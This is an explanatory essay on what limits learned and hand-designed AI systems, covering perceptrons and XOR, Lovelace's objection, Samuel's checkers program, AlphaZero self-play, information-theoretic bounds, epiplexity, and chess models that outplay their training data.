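# What sets the capability limits of learned and explicitly designed systems

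## What learned and designed systems are, and four kinds of limit

A designed system is a computer system whose steps or parameters people chose, or worked out from an explicit model, so that it carries out a known procedure. Examples include a program that sorts names alphabetically and a table of stopping distances calculated from the physics of braking. A learned system gets its parameters from an optimisation process, which uses data or rewards and repeatedly adjusts them to improve a score. Most learned systems in current use are neural networks, including the programs behind today's chatbots and image recognisers.

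A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable numbers in it. It takes a list of numbers (the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, say), adds them up in many different weighted combinations, applies a simple bend or cut-off to each sum, and passes the new list to the next layer, which does much the same again. In the notation that Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) use in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, a network with one intermediate or "hidden" layer computes

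A₁ ρ(A₀x + b₀) + b₁

where x is the input, A₀ and A₁ are tables of multipliers, b₀ and b₁ are lists of offsets, and ρ is the bend. The architecture is the fixed wiring that people choose beforehand: how many layers there are, how wide each one is, which ρ to use. The weights are the adjustable numbers, here the multipliers and offsets together. An architecture with one set of weights computes one function, and with another set it computes another.

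Training is the search for a good set of weights. The developers pick a training objective, the score that training should improve, such as the squared error of a forecast or the probability that a model gives to the word that actually came next. A training run usually starts from random weights. The training program runs the network on some examples, computes the score, calculates which direction to change each weight to improve the score, and changes all the weights slightly in those directions. It repeats these steps until the developers stop the run and keep the weights.

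The line between learned and designed systems is less sharp than the two definitions suggest, because people also design parts of learned systems. Andrej Karpathy's essay *Software 2.0* (2017), which argues in favour of learned programs, describes the difference using a space of all possible programs. An ordinary programmer picks out one point in that space, line by line. The builder of a network specifies a goal and a "rough skeleton", the architecture, which together define a region that optimisation then searches. People still have plenty to decide, and Karpathy expected most of the work to move into collecting and cleaning data. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei quotes his colleague Chris Olah's saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built", but adds in a footnote that developers set the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm.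 Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, likewise points out that these systems are products of human research and engineering.

Designed systems can also contain learned parts. Engineers laid out the stages of older speech recognisers by hand, but several of those stages were statistical models with parameters fitted to recordings. Older image recognisers fed hand-engineered features into a small learned classifier. Some parts are neither learned nor designed. In one version of the Mark I Perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt's team assembled at Cornell in 1959, a plugboard connected 400 photocells at random to 512 inner units, and those connections never changed. Learning changed only the connections from the inner units to the eight outputs, using electric motors that turned dials. It seems more useful to ask where the numbers in each part of a system came from than to classify whole systems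 as learned or designed.

How a system got its weights raises three questions. The first is whether a learned system can do only what its training put into it, as in the old claim that machines merely return what people feed them. The second is how learned representations (the internal quantities that a system computes with) compare with hand-built ones in what they make possible and how far people can rely on them. The third is whether the way a system got its weights changes what it can do once it is in use. People who disagree about these questions often mean different things by "can't", which has at least four meanings here.

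### Four limits

1. What is representable. An architecture can represent a function if some setting of its weights computes that function. If no setting does, more data and longer training are beside the point, and only a change of architecture helps.
2. What is findable. A function is findable if a given training method reaches it with feasible data and computation. Good weights may exist that no known method arrives at.
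3. What the data and the objective determine. Many functions may fit the training examples equally well and differ everywhere else. The objective may also reward something other than what people wanted.
4. What the system can use at run time: how many steps it may take, how much memory it has for intermediate results, and whether it can call on tools such as a calculator.

Learning theory has a piece of bookkeeping that matches a good part of this list. Jiao and colleagues split the shortfall of a trained network, meaning its expected error minus the lowest expected error that any predictor could have, into three parts. Approximation error is the shortfall of the best network that the architecture allows. Statistical error comes from training on a finite sample, so that the score on the sample differs from the score on the whole population. Optimisation error is the gap between the score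 that the training algorithm reached on its sample and the best score possible there. The shortfall, on average over samples, is at most

approximation error + 2 × statistical error + optimisation error.

Approximation error corresponds to what is representable, optimisation error to what is findable, and statistical error mostly to the data. These categories overlap, because extra data can also let a training method find a function it would otherwise miss, which is why the definition of findable mentions data. The sum leaves out two items on the list. It measures error against a given score, so a network that does perfectly on a badly chosen score has no shortfall. It also covers only one fixed function, so it has no term for a system that runs its network many times and writes things down in between.

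The sum is only an upper bound, and it is loose for very large networks. According to *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), some architectures used in practice have so many weights that the usual trade-off between approximation and generalisation suggests learning should be impossible, though the theory does not prove this. The decomposition is therefore useful for sorting failures into kinds, but it is a poor guide to how well a particular large network will do.

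### One unit, worked through

A single artificial neuron with two inputs can show all four limits. Each input, x₁ and x₂, is either 0 or 1. The neuron outputs 1 when the weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds a threshold t, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose we want the unit to compute AND, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If both weights are 1, the sum is 2 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1 otherwise, so any threshold between 1 and 2 works, such as 1.5. These weights are hand-set, meaning that someone calculated them to carry out a chosen procedure, without fitting them to examples.

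The perceptron rule, a learning procedure for such units that goes back to Rosenblatt, can reach the same numbers. When the unit outputs 0 but should have output 1, the rule adds a fixed step to the weight of every input that was on and subtracts the step from the threshold. After the opposite mistake, it does the reverse. If both weights start at 0, the threshold starts at 2.5 and the step is 1, the unit outputs 0 for all four input pairs, which is wrong only for (1, 1). One correction changes both weights to 1 and the threshold to 1.5. Someone given only these three numbers could not tell whether they were learned or designed, and the unit behaves the same either way.

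Now ask the unit for XOR, or "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. No weights give it:

- (0, 0) must give 0, so t ≥ 0.
- (1, 0) and (0, 1) must give 1, so w₁ > t and w₂ > t, and therefore w₁ + w₂ > 2t ≥ t.
- (1, 1) must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t, which contradicts the line above.

The unit draws one straight line across a square whose corners are the four possible inputs, and outputs 1 on one side of the line. XOR needs two opposite corners on one side and the other two on the other, which no straight line can achieve. *The XOR Problem*, a textbook chapter on this example, counts 16 possible functions of two binary inputs and notes that a single unit can compute all of them except XOR and its negation. The perceptron rule also fails on XOR and keeps adjusting the weights forever, but this failure seems to reflect a limit of the unit rather than the rule, because no weights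 would let the unit compute XOR.

A second layer removes the limit. One hidden unit, h₁, has weights 1 and 1 and threshold 0.5, so it turns on when at least one input is on. Another, h₂, is the AND unit from before. The output unit gives h₁ weight 1 and h₂ weight −1, with threshold 0.5.

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
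| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* notes that a network with one hidden layer can represent any function from discrete inputs to discrete outputs if the layer is wide enough, though the width required may be impractically large. So a claim that a network can't do something is nearly always a claim about networks of a certain shape and size.

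A single unit can learn any function it can represent, at least when the training examples cover every case. The University of Washington's *Perceptron Limitations* states that the perceptron rule always settles on correct weights if a straight line can separate the two groups of training examples. That guarantee doesn't hold for a network with a hidden layer. The examples give the correct output but not the correct values of h₁ and h₂, so when the output is wrong, the rule can't determine which hidden weight to correct. When Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their book *Perceptrons* in 1969, anyone could write down XOR weights like those above, but according to *Breaking Through*, a later chapter of the same textbook as *The XOR Problem*, no broadly effective method existed for finding them from examples. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* recounts that the two knew more layers would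 help but doubted that anyone could train them. Many readers took away the much stronger claim that neural networks as such were a dead end.

The missing method was backpropagation, which Paul Werbos described in 1974 and which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made popular in 1986. It replaces the hard threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output, and then works backwards through the layers to find each weight's share of the error. The two-layer network could already represent XOR, and backpropagation provided a way to search for the weights. Unlike the perceptron rule, though, it is not guaranteed to find a solution when one exists. Even on this network, success can depend on the random starting weights.

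The AND unit illustrates the data limit. Suppose the perceptron rule starts with both weights and the threshold at zero, uses a step of 0.5, and cycles through the pairs in the order (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1). After ten corrections it settles on weights 1 and 0.5 with threshold 1. This unit also computes AND, but it differs from the first unit on the input (1, 0.4), which no example covered. The first unit gets a sum of 1.4 against a threshold of 1.5 and outputs 0. The second gets 1.2 against a threshold of 1 and outputs 1. Both outputs are consistent with the four examples, so the second unit's output on this input depended on the starting point and step size.

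A unit with weights −1 and −1 and threshold −1.5 shows how run time limits a system. It computes NAND, the opposite of AND, and no single use of it gives XOR. Four uses can, given memory for the intermediate results: first n = NAND(x₁, x₂), then NAND(x₁, n) and NAND(x₂, n), then the NAND of those two. The weights stay the same throughout, but someone has to supply the memory and the order of the steps, so that part of the system is designed even if the unit is learned. Karpathy counts it as a virtue of ordinary networks that every pass takes the same amount of computation and memory, because this rules out endless loops. The fixed amount also means that a network which runs only once cannot spend longer on a harder input.

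### What the weights settle, and what history settles

A deployed network with fixed weights computes the same function regardless of how those weights were produced. Copying the weights to another machine, or typing them in by hand, produces the same output for every input, provided the arithmetic is the same. When a program picks its output at random, as language models usually do, the function gives the probabilities, and these are also the same. If a system keeps adjusting its weights during use, or keeps notes between sessions, the function it started with no longer fully describes it.

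This shows that training leaves no extra restriction beyond the weights. It doesn't answer most of the questions people have in practice, because the training history determines which function the weights compute. The two AND units had different histories and computed different functions, but the difference did not appear on the four training examples. Nobody can tell how a network with billions of weights will handle an unfamiliar input by inspecting the weights, so knowledge of the data, the objective and the training method may be the best evidence available. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra goes further. "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent," she told Quanta Magazine (2025), adapting a biologist's remark about evolution. Stochastic gradient descent is the standard procedure of making small adjustments to the weights. Her claim is about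 explaining networks, and it is compatible with the view that the weights alone fix the behaviour.

### Average accuracy and worst-case reliability

Expected error, the quantity in the three-part sum, is an average over the inputs a system is likely to receive. Consider a unit that should compute AND but always outputs 0. If (1, 1) turns up once in a thousand cases, the unit is right 99.9% of the time, even though it doesn't compute AND. Worst-case reliability is a stricter standard that requires correctness on every allowed input, including inputs chosen to cause a failure. An adversary could reduce this unit's accuracy to zero by giving it only (1, 1).

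People can test a system with two binary inputs on all four possible cases, but a system with 400 photocells has about 10¹²⁰ possible inputs, even if each photocell registers only light or dark, which is too many to test. Worst-case claims about systems of that size need a proof, which is easier to find when people chose the system's steps for reasons they can state. A designed system can still be unreliable, because its code may contain mistakes and a proof covers only the written specification, which may describe the world incorrectly.

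A learned system's average performance is usually easier to measure than its worst case. Karpathy, though enthusiastic about learned systems, expected that many fields would have to choose between a 90% accurate model that people understand and a 99% accurate one that they don't, and he warned that networks can fail silently. Amodei writes that developers can't fully set the limits on language models' behaviour, which keeps the models out of settings where a few mistakes could do great harm. There are a huge number of possible ways to trick a model into giving up what its filters are meant to hold back, and the only way to learn that a particular trick works is to try it.

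## Programs that learn games from the rules alone

The old claim that machines only return what people put into them is easiest to test on board games, because a programmer can list everything that went into a game-playing program. The usual source for the claim is Ada Lovelace's *Notes by the Translator*, published in 1843 with her translation of an article about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. Lovelace wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints these words together with a warning against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers, so she may have meant to calm enthusiasts more than to prove anything about machines.

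### The argument, premise by premise

People who use the passage as an argument seem to need three premises:

1. A machine does only what its instructions make it do.
2. People wrote the instructions.
3. Whoever writes instructions already has everything that follows from them.

Together these premises imply that a machine can produce nothing its makers did not already have. Lovelace came close to the third premise when she wrote that the engine would help in "making available what we are already acquainted with". But in the longer extract in Libarynth's *the analytical engine*, she went on to say that she expected rearranging the formulas of mathematics to suit the engine would throw new light on the subjects themselves.

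The first premise is true of any digital computer in working order. The second looks weaker once a machine can rewrite its own instructions, a possibility that Turing (1947) raised with the London Mathematical Society in *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*. He suggested that after running for a while, such a machine might have instructions that nobody would recognise and still do useful work, like a pupil who learned much from his master and added much more by his own efforts. A defender of the argument can correctly answer that people also wrote the rule for changing the instructions. But the argument then depends entirely on premise 3, because the people who wrote the rule had never seen the instructions it would produce.

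Premise 3 is false, and Turing (1950) explained why in the "Lady Lovelace's Objection" section of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He wrote that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not calculated enough to know what to expect. He traced the view that machines cannot surprise us to the assumption that a mind presented with a fact immediately sees all its consequences. The assumption is often convenient, but people who forget that it is false come to think that merely working out consequences has no value.

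Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that played checkers by looking a few moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features, such as how freely the pieces could move. One copy of the program adjusted its weights while playing against a second copy whose weights stayed fixed during play. When the second copy lost, it received the first copy's weights. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel reported that a program could learn, in 8 to 10 hours of machine time, to play better than the person who wrote it. He wrote that he had given it the rules, a sense of direction (gaining pieces is good), and an incomplete list of features that might matter, without their weights.

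Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, used Samuel's program as evidence in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, which *Science* published in May 1960. He argued that machines can and do go beyond some of their designers' limitations, which makes them both effective and dangerous. Samuel replied in the same journal that September. Although his own program had beaten him, he insisted that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He said any intentions a machine seems to have are ones the programmer specified, or ones the machine derived from those by rules the programmer also specified.

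Samuel and Wiener were partly addressing different questions, since Samuel cared most about whether a machine could have a will of its own and Wiener about what it could do. But they also used "put in" in different senses. In the narrow sense, people put in only what they specify, such as the rules of checkers and the list of features. In the wide sense, they also put in everything their specification implies, even if nobody has worked it out. Samuel's program refutes the claim in the narrow sense, because nobody specified the weights it used to beat him. No computer could refute it in the wide sense, and neither could a mathematician who proves a new theorem from old axioms. The argument is persuasive only if the reader switches from one sense to the other.

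### AlphaZero's loop

Samuel's list of features still contained a good deal of human knowledge about checkers. DeepMind's program AlphaZero did away with nearly all such knowledge. People supplied the rules (as a simulator that lists legal moves and scores finished games), a search procedure, a network architecture and a training objective, but no human games, opening books or piece values (Silver, Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2018, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*). "From the rules alone" therefore fairly describes what AlphaZero was told about chess, but people also designed its sophisticated way of learning. AlphaZero learns through self-play, which means it produces its own training data by playing against itself, in a loop of four steps.

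1. The network takes a position s and outputs a probability for each move, together with a number v between −1 and 1 that estimates the final result. The weights start out random, so at first both outputs are nearly worthless.
2. A tree search improves on the network's first guess. The program runs 800 simulations from the current position, and each one walks down a growing tree of possible continuations. At every position the simulation takes the move a with the largest value of Q(s,a) + c·P(s,a)·√N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)). Here Q is the average value found so far behind that move, P is the network's probability for it, N(s) and N(s,a) count earlier visits to the position and the move, and c sets how much to explore. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, or the rules do if the game is over. The program then updates the averages along the path.
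3. The program picks a move at random, in proportion to how often the search tried each one, and repeats this for both sides until the game ends. The result z is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a), plus a small penalty on large weights. Here p(a) is the network's probability for move a and π(a) is the share of simulations that the move received. The value estimate moves towards the actual result, and the probabilities move towards the search's preferences. The next games start from the new weights.

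The loop improves the network by training it on the search's corrections to its guesses. Suppose the network gives one capture a probability of 60% and a quiet move 30%. The search looks further ahead, finds that the capture loses the queen, and runs 100 of its 800 simulations on the capture and 650 on the quiet move. Training then moves the network's probabilities towards 12.5% for the capture and about 81% for the quiet move. In similar positions later, the search starts from a better guess and can use its simulations to examine finer differences between moves.

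Without search and the final result of each game, AlphaZero's self-play would not improve its network. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) gives a short proof. If a successor R trains only on samples from its predecessor Q, its expected loss is H(Q) + D(Q‖R). The first term, the entropy of Q, doesn't depend on R. The second measures how far R differs from Q and is smallest, at zero, when R equals Q, so the successor with the lowest loss is identical to its predecessor. AlphaZero avoids this because its network imitates a stronger player, itself plus search, and because the rules of the game determine who won.

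AlphaZero trained on chess for nine hours and 44 million games, which 5,000 specialised chips generated. Silver and colleagues report that it overtook Stockfish, then the strongest conventional chess program, after four hours. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. The same algorithm, trained separately for each game, won 91% of its games against the shogi champion program Elmo and 61% against AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's previous Go program. Match results against particular opponents don't guarantee good play in every position.

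The clearest figures on how much of this strength is in the weights come from AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go through a very similar loop. Its network played strongly without search after training, and search at run time made it far stronger. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser, Simonyan and colleagues, 2017) reports Elo ratings of 5,185 for the full program and 3,055 for the raw network, which played its most probable move with no search. The Elo formula implies that the raw network would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program, but the formula shouldn't be trusted for a gap that large. The raw network was still nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which was rated 3,144 with search.

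### Two theorems that seem to forbid it

Information theory contains two results that look like proofs of the old claim. The data-processing inequality concerns mutual information, written I(X; W), which is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces one's uncertainty about W. If someone computes Y from X without consulting W again, then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W).

Processing can lose information about W but can't add any. The algorithmic counterpart uses Kolmogorov complexity K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x. For any computable transformation f,

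K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on x.

AlphaZero's training program takes the rules of chess and a seed for the random numbers, and produces a trained network. If the run is exactly reproducible, the network's shortest description is no longer than the code, the rules and the seed together, even though its weights fill megabytes. Both theories therefore appear to imply that the program learned almost nothing, which seems absurd. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses AlphaZero as a leading example of this puzzle.

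AlphaZero violates neither theorem. The first hardly applies, because mutual information measures uncertainty about something that could have turned out otherwise, and the rules of chess determine the best move in a position. If W stands for that move, W has zero entropy, so the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0 for the rules, the network and everything else. The second theorem does apply, but it concerns only the length of a description, not the time needed to carry it out. "Run AlphaZero on chess for 700,000 steps from this seed" is a short description, but it takes too long to carry out to be much use to someone who wants to play chess the same day.

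### Tic-tac-toe, worked through

The same thing happens in tic-tac-toe, which is small enough to solve completely. With X going first, a program can generate all 5,478 positions that legal play can reach, including the empty board. The game is over in 958 of them (626 wins for X, 316 wins for O and 16 draws), and a player has to move in the other 4,520.

In tic-tac-toe, a program can give each finished position the value 1 if X has won, −1 if O has won and 0 for a draw. The value of any other position is the highest value among the positions one move later if it is X's turn, and the lowest if it is O's. The program starts from the full boards and works backwards until every position has a value. A best move is any move that leads to a position with the same value as the current one. These instructions take only a few lines and, together with the rules, determine the best moves in every position.

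In a game of tic-tac-toe with the squares numbered 1 to 9 from left to right, top to bottom, X holds the opposite corners 1 and 9, O holds the centre, and O is to move. If O takes another corner, say 3, it threatens the line 3-5-7, so X has to block at 7. That gives X two threats, at 4 and 8, and O can stop only one. If O takes an edge square instead, say 2, the players have to block each other in turn, X at 8, O at 7, X at 3 and O at 6, and X fills the last square for a draw. By symmetry, the other corner also loses and the other edges also draw. O therefore has to take an edge to avoid losing, which follows from the rules even though they contain nothing about corners or edges.

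A table of the best moves in tic-tac-toe needs about 4 bits per position, or a little over 2 kilobytes in total. By the algorithmic inequality, it contains no more information than the rules and the few lines of instructions for computing it. But a player with the table can look up one entry per move and never lose. A player with only the rules, who searches from the empty board without shortcuts, has to go through 255,168 complete games before making the first move, and has to guess if there is only time for a lookup.

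The rules of chess also determine a best move in every position, but with more than 10⁴⁴ possible positions, nobody can compute or store a table of those moves. AlphaZero's network approximates that table. It is a compressed and sometimes wrong summary of the consequences of the rules, learned from an enormous amount of play, and Turing's point about the value of working out consequences applies to it directly.

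### Measuring what computation adds

Finzi and colleagues try to measure this gain by building a time limit into the definition of information. Take a source of data X and a limit T on running time. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within the limit, let P* be the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the program's length in bits. The second is the expected number of bits needed to write down the data using the program's predictions, so better predictions make it smaller. The length of the selected program, |P*|, is the data's epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, which is meant to capture the structure that an observer with limited time can extract. The second term, evaluated at P*, is the data's time-bounded entropy, which captures what still looks random to that observer.

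A string that alternates 0 and 1 has little entropy and little epiplexity. Coin flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than the short one that treats every string as equally likely. The output of a cryptographic random-number generator looks like coin flips to an observer with limited time, even though a short seed determines all of it. If a 128-bit seed produces a million bits, the Shannon entropy of the output is 128 bits, but its time-bounded entropy is close to a million. So a deterministic program can greatly increase time-bounded information, provided that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

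That theorem concerns randomness, but a chess player needs structure. Finzi and colleagues prove much less about structure. Under a similar cryptographic assumption, they show that the epiplexity of some sources grows at least logarithmically with the data's length, which they concede is modest. Their case that computation produces useful structure rests mainly on experiments that estimate epiplexity from training runs. The simple estimate is the area under a network's loss curve above its final loss, so a network that keeps improving for a long time has absorbed a lot. A more rigorous estimate, which uses a teacher network and a student network, is typically several times smaller, but the two estimates mostly rank datasets in the same order.

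One experiment used cellular automata, rows of binary cells in which each cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours. Networks had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Rule 15 produces a periodic pattern, which the networks quickly learned to predict. Rule 30 produces apparent chaos, and they made no progress. Rule 54 produces small moving patterns that collide and interact, and the loss kept falling slowly as training continued, which indicates high epiplexity, or a large amount of learnable structure. The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, so the amount of computation alone doesn't determine how much learnable structure they produce.

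In a second experiment with rule 54, some networks had to predict the final row directly, while others could work through the intermediate rows. With little compute, the direct predictors did better, and their epiplexity rose, probably because they were learning more and more about the moving patterns. Above a certain amount of compute, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, with a much shorter description, presumably because they had found the rule itself and had enough compute to apply it 48 times. The smaller networks used learned structure in place of computation they could not carry out, much as a player without time to search can use the tic-tac-toe table.

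Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games from Lichess, written with either the moves or the final board first. Inferring the moves from the final board is hard, whereas working out the board from the moves only requires tracking the pieces. The board-first order gave a higher loss and higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the board-first network was clearly better at judging which side stood better in a position, but the two kinds of network did equally well at chess puzzles. Finzi and colleagues note that epiplexity measures how much structure a network has learned, which need not be the structure a given task requires.

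### Facts that no amount of self-play supplies

Chess is an unusually favourable case, because the rules determine the answer to every question the program faces. Outside games, much of what a system needs to know could have been different, and there the data-processing inequality does limit what the system can learn by computation. Zenil and colleagues write M for an unknown mechanism in the world, D for a learner's observations of it, B for the learner's background information and Y for whatever the learner computes from D and B. Then I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D, B), however long the computation runs.

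They conclude that computation can still be useful. In one of their examples, a list of n entries contains a single 1 in an unknown position, and a learner can inspect only b entries. With eight entries, the full list contains 3 bits of information about where the 1 is. A learner who can inspect four entries finds the 1 half the time, gaining all 3 bits, and otherwise narrows it down to four positions, gaining 1 bit, for an average of 2 bits. More time lets the learner use more of the data, up to a limit of 3 bits that only a new observation can raise.

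On this account, AlphaZero is not a counterexample, because the rules and the winning condition are fixed independently of the learning player. Likewise, a proof checker that judges proofs or a clock that times a program doesn't depend on the learner's evaluation of itself. But if the learner also has to improve its own judge, the judge may come to reward agreement with the learner's existing evaluations instead of progress. AlphaZero also could not learn through self-play which openings a particular opponent dislikes, since the rules don't determine that.

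In self-play for language models, one model may set the tasks, solve them and mark the answers. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, note that such systems often stop improving after a few rounds. In one that they cite, the task-setter drifted towards trivial problems, such as a function that returns its input unchanged. They argue that a loop keeps improving only if each round's data contains more learnable structure, measured by epiplexity, than the last, and they recommend letting the model grow and seek outside information. This fits the view of Zenil and colleagues, but it adds a problem that a fixed judge doesn't solve, because even with perfect marking the tasks can become too easy or too hard to teach anything.

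### Self-play without a game

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, tested how well self-play works on real-world data when neither player trains on any. Their system has two small networks of the kind used for language models, both starting from random weights. The generator writes short programs in a minimal programming language that can in principle express any computation, and the learner trains to predict the programs' output one byte at a time. Every string of instructions runs without an error. A program can also read random bytes, so it can represent a distribution of outputs.

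It is hard to decide which programs to reward. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding outputs that were hard to predict, but a program can always produce these by printing random bytes. They instead compared two directions of change in the learner's weights: the direction in which a program's output would push them, and the direction in which they have moved since the halfway point of the run so far. Outputs that the learner has mastered barely push the weights, and random bytes push them in no consistent direction. Programs therefore earn a high reward when they extend what the learner has recently been able to learn. The generator trains on this reward by reinforcement learning, and the pool also includes older programs and small mutations of successful ones.

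By round 512, the generator had written programs that print Fibonacci-like, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. Among 164 million programs drawn at random from the same language, Cowsik and colleagues found simple arithmetic sequences but none of these four types. Fresh learners also gained more from programs by later generators, whose outputs had higher epiplexity. The trained learner could also pick up tasks such as reversing a string or adding two numbers from a few examples in its input, without any change to its weights.

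The main test was predicting natural data: web text, photographs, speech, melodies, DNA and computer code. Guessing uniformly gives a loss of 8 bits per byte. With million-parameter learners, averaged in groups of four, self-play reduced the loss as follows.

| Data | Random programs | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.34 |
| Melodies | 7.09 | 2.20 |
| 8-bit audio | 3.93 | 2.27 |
| DNA | 3.02 | 2.29 |
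| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 |

The last row is a useful check, since nothing can predict random bytes. The figure for text is a large improvement on random programs but still poor, because good language models trained on text need about 1 bit per byte or less. Some of the gain may also come from simple regularities. For example, the DNA data uses only eight of the 256 possible byte values, so a predictor that gives those eight equal probability needs only 3 bits per byte.

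Across model sizes up to about 25 million parameters, the loss L fell predictably with the computation C spent on self-play, following L = E + A·C^(−α). For web text, the exponent α was 0.123, so ten times the computation removes about a quarter of the loss above the floor E. Earlier studies that trained directly on text found exponents between 0.048 and 0.099. For formal mathematics and C code, the self-play exponents were lower than the published ones. The comparison is loose because an exponent describes how quickly the loss approaches its floor, not where the floor is. The term "zero data" also needs a small qualification because Cowsik and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate by checking the loss on web text and DNA, though no natural data changed the weights directly.

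On text and code, learners trained on self-play did worse than learners trained on random formal grammars, which people had designed to resemble the nested structure of language. The self-play learners did better on images, music and speech. Starting from self-play weights also reduced the amount of real data needed to converge. A network of 24 million parameters needed 320 million tokens of environmental sound when it started from self-play weights and 496 million when it started from random weights. For images, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. The difference in loss had shrunk considerably by the end of training, though, and the comparison leaves out the computation spent on self-play.

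To explain the floor, Cowsik and colleagues propose that the loss has the form

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ,

where N is the size of the model. D_u is the amount of universal structure it has met, such as copying, counting and nesting, and D_c is the amount of contingent information, meaning facts that belong to one particular world or dataset, such as how English words are spelled. (C is a constant here, no longer the computation.) Self-play can increase D_u without limit but leaves D_c where it was. The term B/D_c^β therefore never shrinks, and it adds to the error that remains after any amount of self-play. The formula can't be quite right at the extreme, since the term becomes infinite when D_c is zero, and Cowsik and colleagues offer it as an interpretation of their curves without testing its parts separately. They add that the higher floor is unavoidable only for a model that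 can read a limited amount of input at once. With unlimited input, a model might in theory learn any subject from what it reads at run time, but the facts would still have to come from outside.

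## Models trained to imitate weaker players

AlphaZero's network improved because it imitated a player stronger than itself. A language model starts its training by predicting the next word of text that people have written. It has no search to improve on that text and no final result to check it against. This suggests that the model can at best equal the people who wrote the text. Chess is a good test, because ratings measure the skill of both the model and the players it imitates.

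### Chess models with a rating cap

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained several transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on games from the chess site Lichess. Each network had 50 million weights and learned only to predict the next character in the text of a game. The researchers gave it neither the rules nor a picture of the board. They started with about a billion games from 2023 and kept only those by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500, depending on the model. They rated each model over 300 games against Stockfish at three levels of strength. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five tries lost the game.

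The model trained on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1450, and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent is expected to score about 93%, so the first model was far stronger than anyone it had learned from. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating.

The gains depended on temperature, a setting that controls how a program picks a move from the model's probabilities. The program usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same, so a move with a probability of 60% is played 60% of the time. If the only other move has a probability of 40%, lowering τ to 0.1 raises the first move's probability to about 98%. The models beat their caps only at low temperatures,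 and the ratings near 1500 came at τ = 0.001, where the program nearly always plays the most probable move.

### Why the commonest answer can beat every teacher

Zhang and colleagues prove results for an idealised version of this set-up, in which several teachers answer questions from the same pool, each equally often, and the model has unlimited data and fits it perfectly. The model's probabilities are then the average of the teachers' probabilities. If the model samples at a temperature of 1, its expected score is the average of the teachers' scores, which can't exceed the best teacher's. At a low enough temperature, the model beats the best teacher if and only if its most probable answers score higher than the best teacher's answers.

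Suppose three teachers answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right on 0.6³ = 21.6% of the questions, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%. A model that has learned their answers perfectly scores as follows:

| Teachers who are right | Share of questions | Chance that a sampled answer is right | Is the commonest answer right? |
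|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 100% | yes |
| 2 | 43.2% | 67% | yes |
| 1 | 28.8% | 33% | no |
| 0 | 6.4% | 0% | no |
| All questions | 100% | 60% | on 64.8% |

Low temperature therefore acts as a majority vote, which here raises accuracy from 60% to 64.8%. With 101 independent teachers of the same accuracy, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. But if the three teachers share their errors, they all answer the same 60% of questions correctly and the vote gains nothing. The vote lowers accuracy if each of the three is right only 40% of the time, again independently, because the majority is then right on 35.2% of questions.

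A model can outperform a single teacher if the teacher's errors are random. Zhang and colleagues consider a teacher who knows the best answer but sometimes picks one at random instead. Over many examples the best answer is still the most common, so the model at low temperature plays as the teacher would without the errors. They also prove a theorem about teachers who each know one part of the subject and guess at random elsewhere. The model outperforms all of them if the test includes at least two of those parts.

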